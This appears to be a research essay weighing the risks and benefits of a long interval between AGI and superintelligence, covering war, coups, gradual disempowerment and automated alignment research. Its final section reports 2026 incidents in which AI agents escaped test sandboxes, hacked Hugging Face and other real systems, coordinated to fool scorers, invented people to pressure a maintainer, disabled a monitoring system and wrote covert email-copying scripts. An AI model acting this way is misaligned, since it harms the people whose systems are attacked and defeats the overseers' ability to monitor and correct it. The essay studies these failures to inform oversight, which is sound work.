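No two states with AGI have ever confronted each other, so nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent. Nobody has used one in war since August 1945, and at least two hostile states have had them since 1949. That is reassuring, but it leaves a wide range of yearly risks plausible. If the risk of nuclear war had been 4% every year, the world would have had less than a 4% chance of avoiding one for 81 years, so a yearly risk that high looks unlikely. The chance of avoiding one would have been 44% at a yearly risk of 1%, and 92% at 0.1%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, which makes it weak evidence for choosing between them,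 even though one risk is ten times the other.

We can also learn something from near misses. In October 1962, officers on a Soviet submarine near Cuba considered firing a nuclear torpedo while American ships were dropping small depth charges to force the submarine to the surface. By most accounts, one of the officers, Vasily Arkhipov, talked the captain out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm.

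The yearly risk of war from such cases depends on how often they happen and how likely each is to end in war. Suppose there is a serious near miss every ten years. If one in ten leads to war, the yearly risk is 1%, and if one in a hundred does, it is 0.1%. Historians can estimate how often near misses happen, apart from those that governments have kept secret, but they can't observe how likely each was to end in war. People stopped the escalation both times, which may be reassuring or may only show that the world got lucky with who was on duty.

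Those two cases are also a reason to be wary of removing people from such decisions, because in both, somebody hesitated. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who notes that an AI programmed to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban Missile Crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

A nuclear war would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. McAleese's figure of 0.003% a year covers existential risk from nuclear war, natural disasters and environmental damage combined. If that figure is right and the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1%, at most about one nuclear war in 330 would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Anyone who thinks a war fought with AGI would be existential more often than that needs to give a reason, such as that the winner could rule the world or that the weapons would be worse.

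If the rivals stop racing, the yearly danger of war should fall as the interval lengthens. During the Cold War, the superpowers took decades to learn to manage nuclear crises, and as Rendall and colleagues point out, states don't yet have similar procedures for AI more advanced than humans. With time, they could develop some. But if both sides are secretly trying to reach superintelligence, the temptation to attack grows as one of them gets close. Ten years under an agreement that both sides can check might be much safer than two years of racing, because much of the fear is about what happens when the interval ends.

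### Seizure of power by a few people

An ambitious leader might use an obedient AGI to seize power at home, without fighting another country. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observes that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders or join a revolt. A coup fails if too many soldiers refuse to take part. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials, and followed every order, a coup would need far fewer people.

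People who control AGI could use it to seize or keep power. An elected president could order AI systems to help him ignore a court or cancel an election. An engineer could secretly train a model to be loyal to one person before the army and the ministries installed thousands of copies of it. Or a company could keep its best model to itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack far better than anyone who wanted to stop it. Obedient AI would make most of these schemes easier. AI that refused illegal orders would offer some protection, but it would no longer do whatever its owner said.

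Nobody has yet seized a country in this way, so there are no past cases to use in estimating the yearly risk. Past coups show that people are willing to try, but those coups depended on winning over enough armed humans, and AI might remove that obstacle. The case for the danger therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how power works.

People plotting to seize power with AI would have to put AI systems in charge of the army and the police and remove the people who could keep those systems in check. If the AI had aims of its own, it could then very easily take power from the plotters, so some attempts at a human takeover might end in an AI takeover. This risk might deter careful plotters, but not everyone who launches a coup is careful.

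A better protection is for other people to have AGI as well. Courts, opposition parties, rival companies and foreign governments could use theirs to uncover a plot or resist it. But this conflicts with the remedy for the danger Herd describes, which is to keep AGI in a few hands. That makes a contest among many owners less likely, but makes it easier for one of the few to take over. Whether to spread AGI or restrict it depends partly on which danger is greater, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

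A dictatorship in one country would be a disaster for its people but not an existential catastrophe, because dictators die, their successors quarrel, and other countries can outgrow the dictatorship. With AGI, a regime could perhaps avoid these problems, since AI systems could keep carrying out the founder's instructions after his death and detect every conspiracy early. The catastrophe would be existential only if the regime also controlled the whole world or prevented the rest of it from recovering.

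The risk of a power grab is probably high soon after AGI arrives, when one company or government may be well ahead and few laws govern who may give its systems orders. The risk could fall once outsiders can inspect models for hidden loyalties and several officials have to approve any military use, but it would rise if the army automated before these safeguards existed. Some risk would continue even with safeguards, because each new leader would get the same opportunity. If a country with an obedient AI army changed its leader every five years, and each leader had a 1% chance of using the army to stay in power for good, the chance of a permanent takeover within fifty years would be about 10%.

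### Gradual loss of human influence

The last danger could arise without a war, a coup or anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' less visible dependence on people matters more. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe them and pass them on.

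In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would fall towards zero, and most people would have much less to spend unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale. Companies would then have less reason to produce what people want.

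Governments would change for a similar reason. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to a "rentier state", which gets most of its money from a resource such as oil. Rentier states tend to depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. This would be even more true of an AI-powered state, because it wouldn't need human soldiers or officials either and could stop protests before they began.

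"Gradual Disempowerment" expects competition to push companies and countries to hand more work and decisions to AI. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that restricted AI might fall behind its rivals. Using one institution to correct another may only move the problem. For instance, if the government supported everyone who had lost a job to AI, people would come to depend on a government that no longer needed them.

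At first the change could look like success. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version in which people are richer than ever but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford to live. That could lead to human extinction without anyone intending it.

They also ask whether humans who kept formal control of AGI would still control it in practice. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. Oversight boards might keep meeting but be unable to understand what the AI systems were doing without asking other AI systems. A government might still have the legal right to switch off the AI that ran its hospitals, tax offices and power stations, but be unable to do so without causing a collapse.

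Deference to AI advisers is a serious problem for anyone who wants a long interval before superintelligence, because the extra time is useful only if people can still judge whether a superintelligence would be safe and can still refuse to launch one. In a fifty-year interval, people might have real control for ten years and then spend forty approving whatever their AI advisers recommended.

Herd attaches more weight to formal control. A commenter on his post argued that if AI progressed slowly, people would gradually hand over more decisions to it, and that losing control peacefully was more plausible than a war among human owners. The commenter still considered the peaceful version unlikely, mainly because superintelligence would make people irrelevant sooner. Herd answered that an AI-run economy with humans nominally in charge is very different from one where they are not. He thinks people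 could retire in comfort if they kept nominal control, but otherwise he expects AI to leave humanity extinct or keep a few people out of historical interest. He may be right about obedient AI, which could follow a rarely used order as readily as a common one, but someone would still have to understand the situation well enough to give that order.

The evidence for gradual disempowerment is mostly historical analogy, and it is mixed. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil, and it has stayed one. This suggests strong institutions can survive oil wealth, although Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. People may also own the AI and live off the profits, but Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's counterexample that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite owning so much at the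 start.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like this assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption does seem doubtful. Millions of people who had just lost their jobs could still vote to restrict AI, long before they became powerless. A serious economic crisis might also cut off the money for building more AI. But halting progress would not be enough to prevent the problem, because AGI can by definition already do nearly all intellectual work. People would have to restrict how companies and governments used it.

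Kulveit and colleagues suggest restrictions, including mandatory human oversight of important decisions and higher taxes on AI revenue. They regard these restrictions mostly as stopgaps, since people will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They also propose tracking the share of income that goes to workers and the share of major company decisions that AI makes, which would at least give some warning.

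Of the five dangers, this one most clearly grows with time. In the first year of AGI, most institutions would still rely on people, and reversing course would be fairly easy. Each year after that, fewer people would know how to do the work themselves, and more organisations would have reasons to resist going back. The speed of this change is uncertain. Andrew Critch, a researcher quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI and dies out as a result, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. His estimate is a personal judgement and unusually high. If he were right about the speed, even a ten-year interval would be long enough for this to happen.

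### Comparing the five dangers

The five dangers overlap, so adding up separate estimates would count some catastrophes twice. For example, a government that fears a rival's coup might start a war, and an owner who wins Herd's contest has also seized power. Nobody has measured how any of these risks would change over an interval, so the directions in the table are judgements based on the mechanisms and evidence above.

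| Danger | One-off or continuing | Rising or falling as the interval lengthens | Existential or merely catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread to many owners | Continuing | Rises with the number of owners, unless the first few stop the spread | Existential if one owner wins permanent control or launches an unsafe superintelligence |
| Mass-casualty misuse | Continuing | Probably rises at first, then falls if defences catch up | Usually catastrophic; existential only if the survivors could never recover |
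| War between states | Continuing, with peaks during crises | Falls if rivals stop racing; rises if one gets close to superintelligence | Usually catastrophic; existential if civilisation never recovers or the winner rules for good |
| Seizure of power by a few people | A peak soon after AGI arrives, then a smaller risk with each new leader | Falls if safeguards come before armies automate; otherwise rises | Existential only if the regime is permanent and blocks recovery worldwide |
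| Gradual loss of human influence | Continuing | Rises | Existential if people can't regain their influence |

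## What does a longer period of oversight buy?

Supporters of a long interval think people could use the time well enough to outweigh these five dangers. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith counts restraint as one of three things that safe development needs, along with progress on safety methods and the ability to judge how risky a system is. Restraint gives people time to improve the other two.

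"Longer" can mean anything from a few months to a decade. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by how much time they would allow for safety work. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, and action by the US government might allow one to three years. A leading company that used its head start for safety might have two to nine months. Nine months is too short to negotiate most treaties, so a company's head start would be useful mainly for research.

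### Safety research on the real systems

Until AGI exists, safety researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which findings will still hold. Between AGI and superintelligence, they could test AGI itself, look at its inner workings, change its training and check whether the effects last. AGI could also do much of the research, which would transform a small field. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers at about 300 in 2023, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning.

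AI can already do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten common faults to fix. Four concern honesty: deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), hallucination (making claims that a source doesn't support) and concealing uncertainty. The other six are jailbreaks (a user tricks a model into helping with something harmful), prompt injection (a model follows instructions hidden in a document), privacy violations, power seeking, social bias and reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in the goal instead of doing what the user wants).

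For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. Three to five tests measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. The score was the geometric mean of those results, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

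The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on tests the agents had not known about, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 human researchers to propose methods. All had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, with an average of 2.5 years, and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

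Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because each human submitted a written proposal for the team to implement and could not revise it, whereas an agent could try something, read the score and try again. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores, so it is partly luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's other abilities. Some of those ideas might have needed only a small correction that the humans would have made after seeing one result.

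The study is stronger evidence that agents can search cheaply than that they have better ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose the tests, agents look for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. People may not need to supply the starting idea, since 30 runs that began from a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not.

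Another of their experiments is closer to what people would want from AI during the interval, which is help making its successor safe. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's capability index. Superintelligence would presumably be much further ahead of the AGI that helped to align it.

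The study's original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title describes the results better because it drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". Agents can improve a score when somebody already knows what the fault is and how to measure it, but the most dangerous faults of a new system may be ones nobody has thought to test for.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive them. It focuses on tasks that have no clear measure of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding what an honesty test implies about a far more capable system. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. The evidence may also be less independent than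 it looks, because tests that share a blind spot can all fail together.

More time lets people check more of the work, but it also lets agents produce far more work to check. Carlsmith replies in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that people can have automated researchers test and improve the methods for evaluating research. For instance, agents could plant errors in thousands of papers and measure which review methods catch them. That would help with the kinds of error that people can plant, but less with arguments too difficult for any human to follow, which Bowkis and colleagues also expect.

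### Correcting mistakes in time

Even good research leaves mistakes, and people need time to notice them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares the problem to stopping a car, where perfect brakes are no use if the driver has no time to react. AI could also help detect danger faster, as the same page acknowledges, but a person who has to approve the response still needs time to understand it.

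Anthropic researchers have described how correction might work. Developers audit a model several times during training with many different methods. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change their plans and explain as best they can why the problem seems so hard.

Suppose one round of this takes six weeks and removes a fifth of the remaining serious faults. A company with two months has time for one round, which leaves 80% of the faults, while two years allows 17 rounds, which leave about 2%. Real progress would be less smooth, and extra rounds don't remove faults that the audits can't detect. They could even do harm, because developers who retrain a model until it passes the audits may teach it to pass without removing its faults.

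### Keeping the choice open

Waiting lets people learn more before they decide whether to launch superintelligence, a step they may be unable to reverse. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open in this way "option value."

Suppose a design has a 30% chance of a fatal flaw, and another year of testing would expose half of all such flaws. Launching today carries a 30% risk. If the yearly hazard is 2% and people refuse to launch a design that fails its tests, waiting a year carries a risk of about 17%: 2% from the year itself and 14.7% from flaws that the tests miss. In another 14.7% of cases, they find a flaw and can still decide what to do next, though every option will add some risk.

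The benefit of waiting depends entirely on whether the people in control would refuse to launch a design that failed its tests. Waiting a year would raise the risk from 30% to 31.4% if they would launch the same design whatever the tests showed. If they would act on the results, the tests would need to catch only about one flaw in twenty to offset the risk of waiting that year, leaving aside the risks of any further delay.

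Waiting can also remove options. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they wanted to. If training methods keep improving, for example, a small, easily hidden data centre might eventually be enough to build a dangerous system. A rival might launch first, or people might come to depend so heavily on AI advisers that they no longer made a real choice. In any of these cases, a government that waited ten years to decide could have lost the choice by then.

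The argument is also weaker if people could switch off a superintelligence after launching it, because the launch would then be an experiment they could end. The argument is strongest when a launch can't be undone, the next year will bring useful information, and the people waiting can stop everyone else from launching.

### Defences and institutions

A longer interval might also give the rest of society time to catch up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate this by imagining the century after 1925 at ten times its real speed. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide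 how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that having to decide within a day would have led to a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

People and parliaments would not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. By their figures, AGI alone could produce much of the acceleration, so postponing superintelligence might not solve the problem.

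They estimate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's progress, or 10,000-fold allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They also estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5 times a year. If AI stopped improving once its research effort equalled that of all human researchers, but computing power kept growing at that rate, total research effort would still grow nearly 5,000-fold in ten years. Chip production may not be able to sustain that growth for a decade, but simply stopping at AGI might not give institutions much more time for each decision. People would probably also have to limit how much research AGI did, or steer that research towards defence.

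Steering could help a great deal with defences that are slow to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend germ-killing ultraviolet lights for indoor spaces, stocks of protective equipment, and systems to identify and track new pathogens. They also note that people spend more on safety as they get richer, so a world that had some of AGI's wealth before it faced the worst dangers would probably be more careful. But they expect the technology explosion to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, which is a reason against a long interval.

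People who want to hurry can answer that an aligned superintelligence would build better defences and institutions than humans could. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people can leave some problems to it. They see little point in humans searching for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better, and limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late.

Other problems can't wait for superintelligence, either because they arise before it or because the chance to solve them disappears. A group that used AGI to seize a country would also control any superintelligence the country built later, so nobody else could use it to restore democracy. Treaties take years to negotiate, politicians serve terms of several years, and the people who will make decisions about AI need time to learn about it. A superintelligence might not be able to speed these up much.

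Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might both accept a deal that guarantees each of them at least 20% of the world's power and resources, because a guaranteed 20% is better than a 20% chance of everything. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to sign. Postponing superintelligence gives them more time to reach such a deal, but if they keep racing, one may pull clearly ahead and lose interest. The extra time is therefore useful mainly if they start negotiating early.

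### Whether research on AGI carries over to superintelligence

The case for research depends on what people learn from AGI still being true of superintelligence. MIRI argues that many of the important faults don't appear in AI that is too weak to be dangerous. Whatever an AI wants, it has a reason to behave well while people could still correct it or switch it off, and it loses that reason once it could defeat humanity. MIRI compares testing an AI in safe conditions to judging whether somebody would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

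Critics of this argument accept that there will be a first time when an AI could take over, but they deny that earlier evidence then becomes worthless. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, although many things are different there. To show that a safety method will fail, one has to name a difference that would break it. The most worrying possibility is that the AI is already hiding its aims and waiting for an opportunity, in which case good behaviour in tests means very little. If researchers could show that it wasn't doing this, other tests would become much more informative.

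A defender of MIRI's view imagines that two dozen things change when AI becomes powerful enough to take over. Researchers have already seen early signs of 12 of them and can predict another six, which leaves six surprises. If each surprise independently has a 10% chance of defeating the safety methods, the methods have a 53% chance of surviving all six. If another few years of research on AGI halved the number of surprises, that chance would rise to 73%. If each surprise had only a 1% chance of defeating the methods, the same research would raise their chance of surviving from 94% to 97%. Research therefore reduces the risk even if it leaves gaps, unless it finds only the harmless surprises.

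The experiments so far favour the critics only weakly. Chen and colleagues' methods carried over to larger models and to tests the agents had never seen. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied the closely related problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Their agents also outperformed human researchers. All of these models were too weak to take over the world, so the results cannot show what happens when a model becomes able to.

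MIRI itself wants a delay that might have to last several generations of researchers, and its argument is not a reason to hurry. If tests on AGI teach researchers little about superintelligence, they need a theory that explains why a system would stay safe after it became more powerful, and two extra years of audits would not replace that theory. The dispute is therefore mainly about how long the interval would have to be. A few years could remove much of the risk if research carries over well from AGI to superintelligence, but might achieve almost nothing if it carries over badly. In that case, supporters of a long interval would have to defend waiting for decades, with the much larger cumulative risk that involves.

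### Whether returns diminish

Later months may also achieve less than earlier ones. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse's 600-fold figure reflects diminishing returns in research generally, as new ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Safety research may also slow down because tests take longer. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each needed only half an hour of training, but some faults may appear only when an AI has worked on its own for days, and testing a method against those takes far longer.

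Diminishing returns to research limit how long people should wait, but they are a weak argument for not waiting at all. Suppose the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe starts at 30%, and each year of research removes a third of the remaining risk. The first year lowers the risk by ten percentage points, and the fifth by about two. If waiting carries a 2% risk of catastrophe each year, people should wait five years. If that yearly risk is 0.1%, they should wait twelve.

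If only a limited pause is possible, its timing also matters. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers a plan for a pause before handing safety work over to AI. It favours accepting some extra risk of losing control at earlier stages to leave more time later for making the handover safe. Later systems are better research assistants and more closely resemble superintelligence, but they are also more dangerous to keep running. If most of the danger comes in the last stage before superintelligence, a developer who saves all the time for that stage has to be very confident in the safeguards.

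### Whether people would use the time for safety

AI that can do safety research can also do the research that makes AI more powerful, and companies make money from more powerful AI. In August, OpenAI withdrew computing power from its most restricted models, but work on other models made up for most of the reduction, which suggests how easily effort can move. Bowkis and colleagues add that progress in capabilities is generally easier to measure than progress in alignment, so agents may speed up capabilities more.

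Suppose what people know about safety doubles every year, but what they need to know doubles every eight months. After a year they know twice as much but need to know 2.8 times as much, so they are less prepared than when they started, even though every safety researcher has made real progress.

This is a good objection to a long interval with no limits on what people do during it. The best reply is to stop or slow the growth of capabilities during the interval, so that researchers learn more while the amount they need to know stays roughly level. Stopping completely may not be ideal, because better AI would also help with safety research. A government or company could instead reserve a fixed share of its computing power for safety, and allow a more capable model only when research on the current one had met targets set in advance. Without a rule of this kind, it is hard to see why extra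 years would reduce the risk at all.

### How to measure what a month buys

Chen and colleagues found that scores rose over two days on faults they had chosen beforehand. To find out whether months of research make a stronger system safer, researchers would need to vary the number of months and test the results on a system the safety teams had never seen.

A company could test how much extra time helps by using two successive models. Several similar teams, each with the same AI assistants and computing power, would work with the weaker model for one, three, six or twelve months, without access to the stronger one. Each team would then submit its safety methods, list the faults it expected in the stronger model, and estimate how likely each fault was to remain after the methods were applied. Independent auditors would apply the methods unchanged to the stronger model and look for serious faults,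 including some they had planted without telling the teams.

If extra time helped, teams with more of it would leave fewer serious faults and give more accurate estimates. Accuracy matters because a team that fixes half the faults but believes it has fixed them all may launch something it shouldn't. Repeating the experiment with larger gaps in ability between the models would show whether the benefit shrinks as the gap grows, which is the part of MIRI's argument that people can test safely. A cheaper version would use models already released, as Chen and colleagues suggest for training AI to predict new faults. Researchers would have to make sure the AI hadn't already read about those faults.

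No experiment of this kind could measure existential risk directly. In the earlier example with a 2% yearly hazard, another year only had to raise the chance of success from 70% to 71.4% to offset the hazard. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly 17,000 launches with the extra year and as many without it. But the experiment could detect a large effect. If six more months halved the number of serious faults that got through, and this remained true as the gap between the models grew, a delay of a few years would look worthwhile even at a fairly high yearly hazard. If the extra months made no detectable difference, the case for a longer interval would have to depend on defences, institutions and the hope of a better theory.

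## Has human oversight of advanced AI held so far?

Both sides of the argument assume that people can oversee AGI for a while, but they disagree about how long. The best evidence so far comes from the systems of 2026, because companies now run thousands of AI agents at once on long tasks with little supervision. That year, agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers without anyone intending it, and the companies took days or months to notice.

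### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to get a passing score. Some of them got onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

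OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. One agent acted as an organiser and handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

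OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others and getting forbidden access to the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a test but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, but within a day an agent had internet access again.

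Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, another alarm alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems. More than two and a half hours after that alarm, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI's staff connected this attack to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July.

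Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI detected or responded to the attack, so the account of the missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". No court has tested those claims, but OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

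### Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic looked for similar cases in 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the tests, Claude was asked to attack a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

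The three incidents involved three models, which responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected the same, then reasoned that everything was a simulation after all, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better, and rightly adds that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the company disclosed a fourth incident in September.

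The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, caught its own case much faster. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour.

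Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and none tried to break out of the test environment. AISI found no evidence of harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

### How long failures went unnoticed

The longer people take to notice a failure, the more an AI system can do before anyone stops it. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofit groups against five AI developers, lists several incidents. In one, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database connected to Medicare in June, OpenAI discovered it in August, and the Australian government learned of it in September. The delay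 until August reflects how well OpenAI was monitoring its agents. The further delay until September was a choice, or at least the result of a slow procedure, and the people who ran the database could not respond during that time.

In the table, "discovered" means discovered by the organisation running the agents.

| Case | Began | Discovered | Time undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest incident | April | 24 July | About three months |
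| Australian Medicare system | June | August | About two months |
| Hugging Face attack | 11 July | 20 July | Nine days |
| AISI's hacking exercise | 25 July | 28 July | Three days |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | 20 September | Minutes, according to California |

The delays seem to shrink over the year, and some of that improvement is probably real, since every organisation in the table tightened its monitoring after July. But the table would show some improvement even if nothing had changed, because a September incident that takes six months to find won't be listed until March. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had rated two newly disclosed incidents "critical" and had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

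Detecting a failure also doesn't guarantee that it will be stopped quickly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the state's account of the September case, in which an agent escaped its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes.

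Slow detection matters more as failures become more common. If ten incidents begin every month and each goes unnoticed for two months, about twenty are in progress undetected at any time. If people notice each one within an hour, there are usually none. A society that has to oversee AGI for ten years would want to detect incidents about that quickly before the agents can do lasting damage in an afternoon.

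### How many incidents there were

Published counts of incidents range from a few dozen to tens of thousands. OpenAI began reporting incidents under a new disclosure framework in September, starting with six (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It had made 27 public by the time California sued in mid-November. The state claims that OpenAI had privately admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (KPBS, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

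METR has documented 44 cases across several developers in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) gives by far the largest figure, which covers investigations by OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers. These figures are compatible because each depends on what people counted as an incident and how hard they looked. For example, Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked more than 20,000 agent decisions in August, and each block could count as a failure by the agent or a success for oversight.

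Two of the later incidents seem to have caused little damage but are worrying because of what the agents did. In October, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026) reported that agents had interfered with one of the systems meant to monitor them. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* quotes the company's guess that the behaviour came from training models to resist malicious instructions, which would mean that a safety measure caused a new fault.

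### What the developers say about their monitoring

OpenAI's main remedy is to monitor its models' reasoning. The models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second AI system can read it and alert staff. Before July, OpenAI used this monitoring mostly on internal coding work. It has since extended the monitoring to training and testing its leading models, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

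That is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing, including their attempts to deceive the scorer. But it is easier to design a monitor that catches a known incident than one that catches the next one. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody acted on the one on 27 June.

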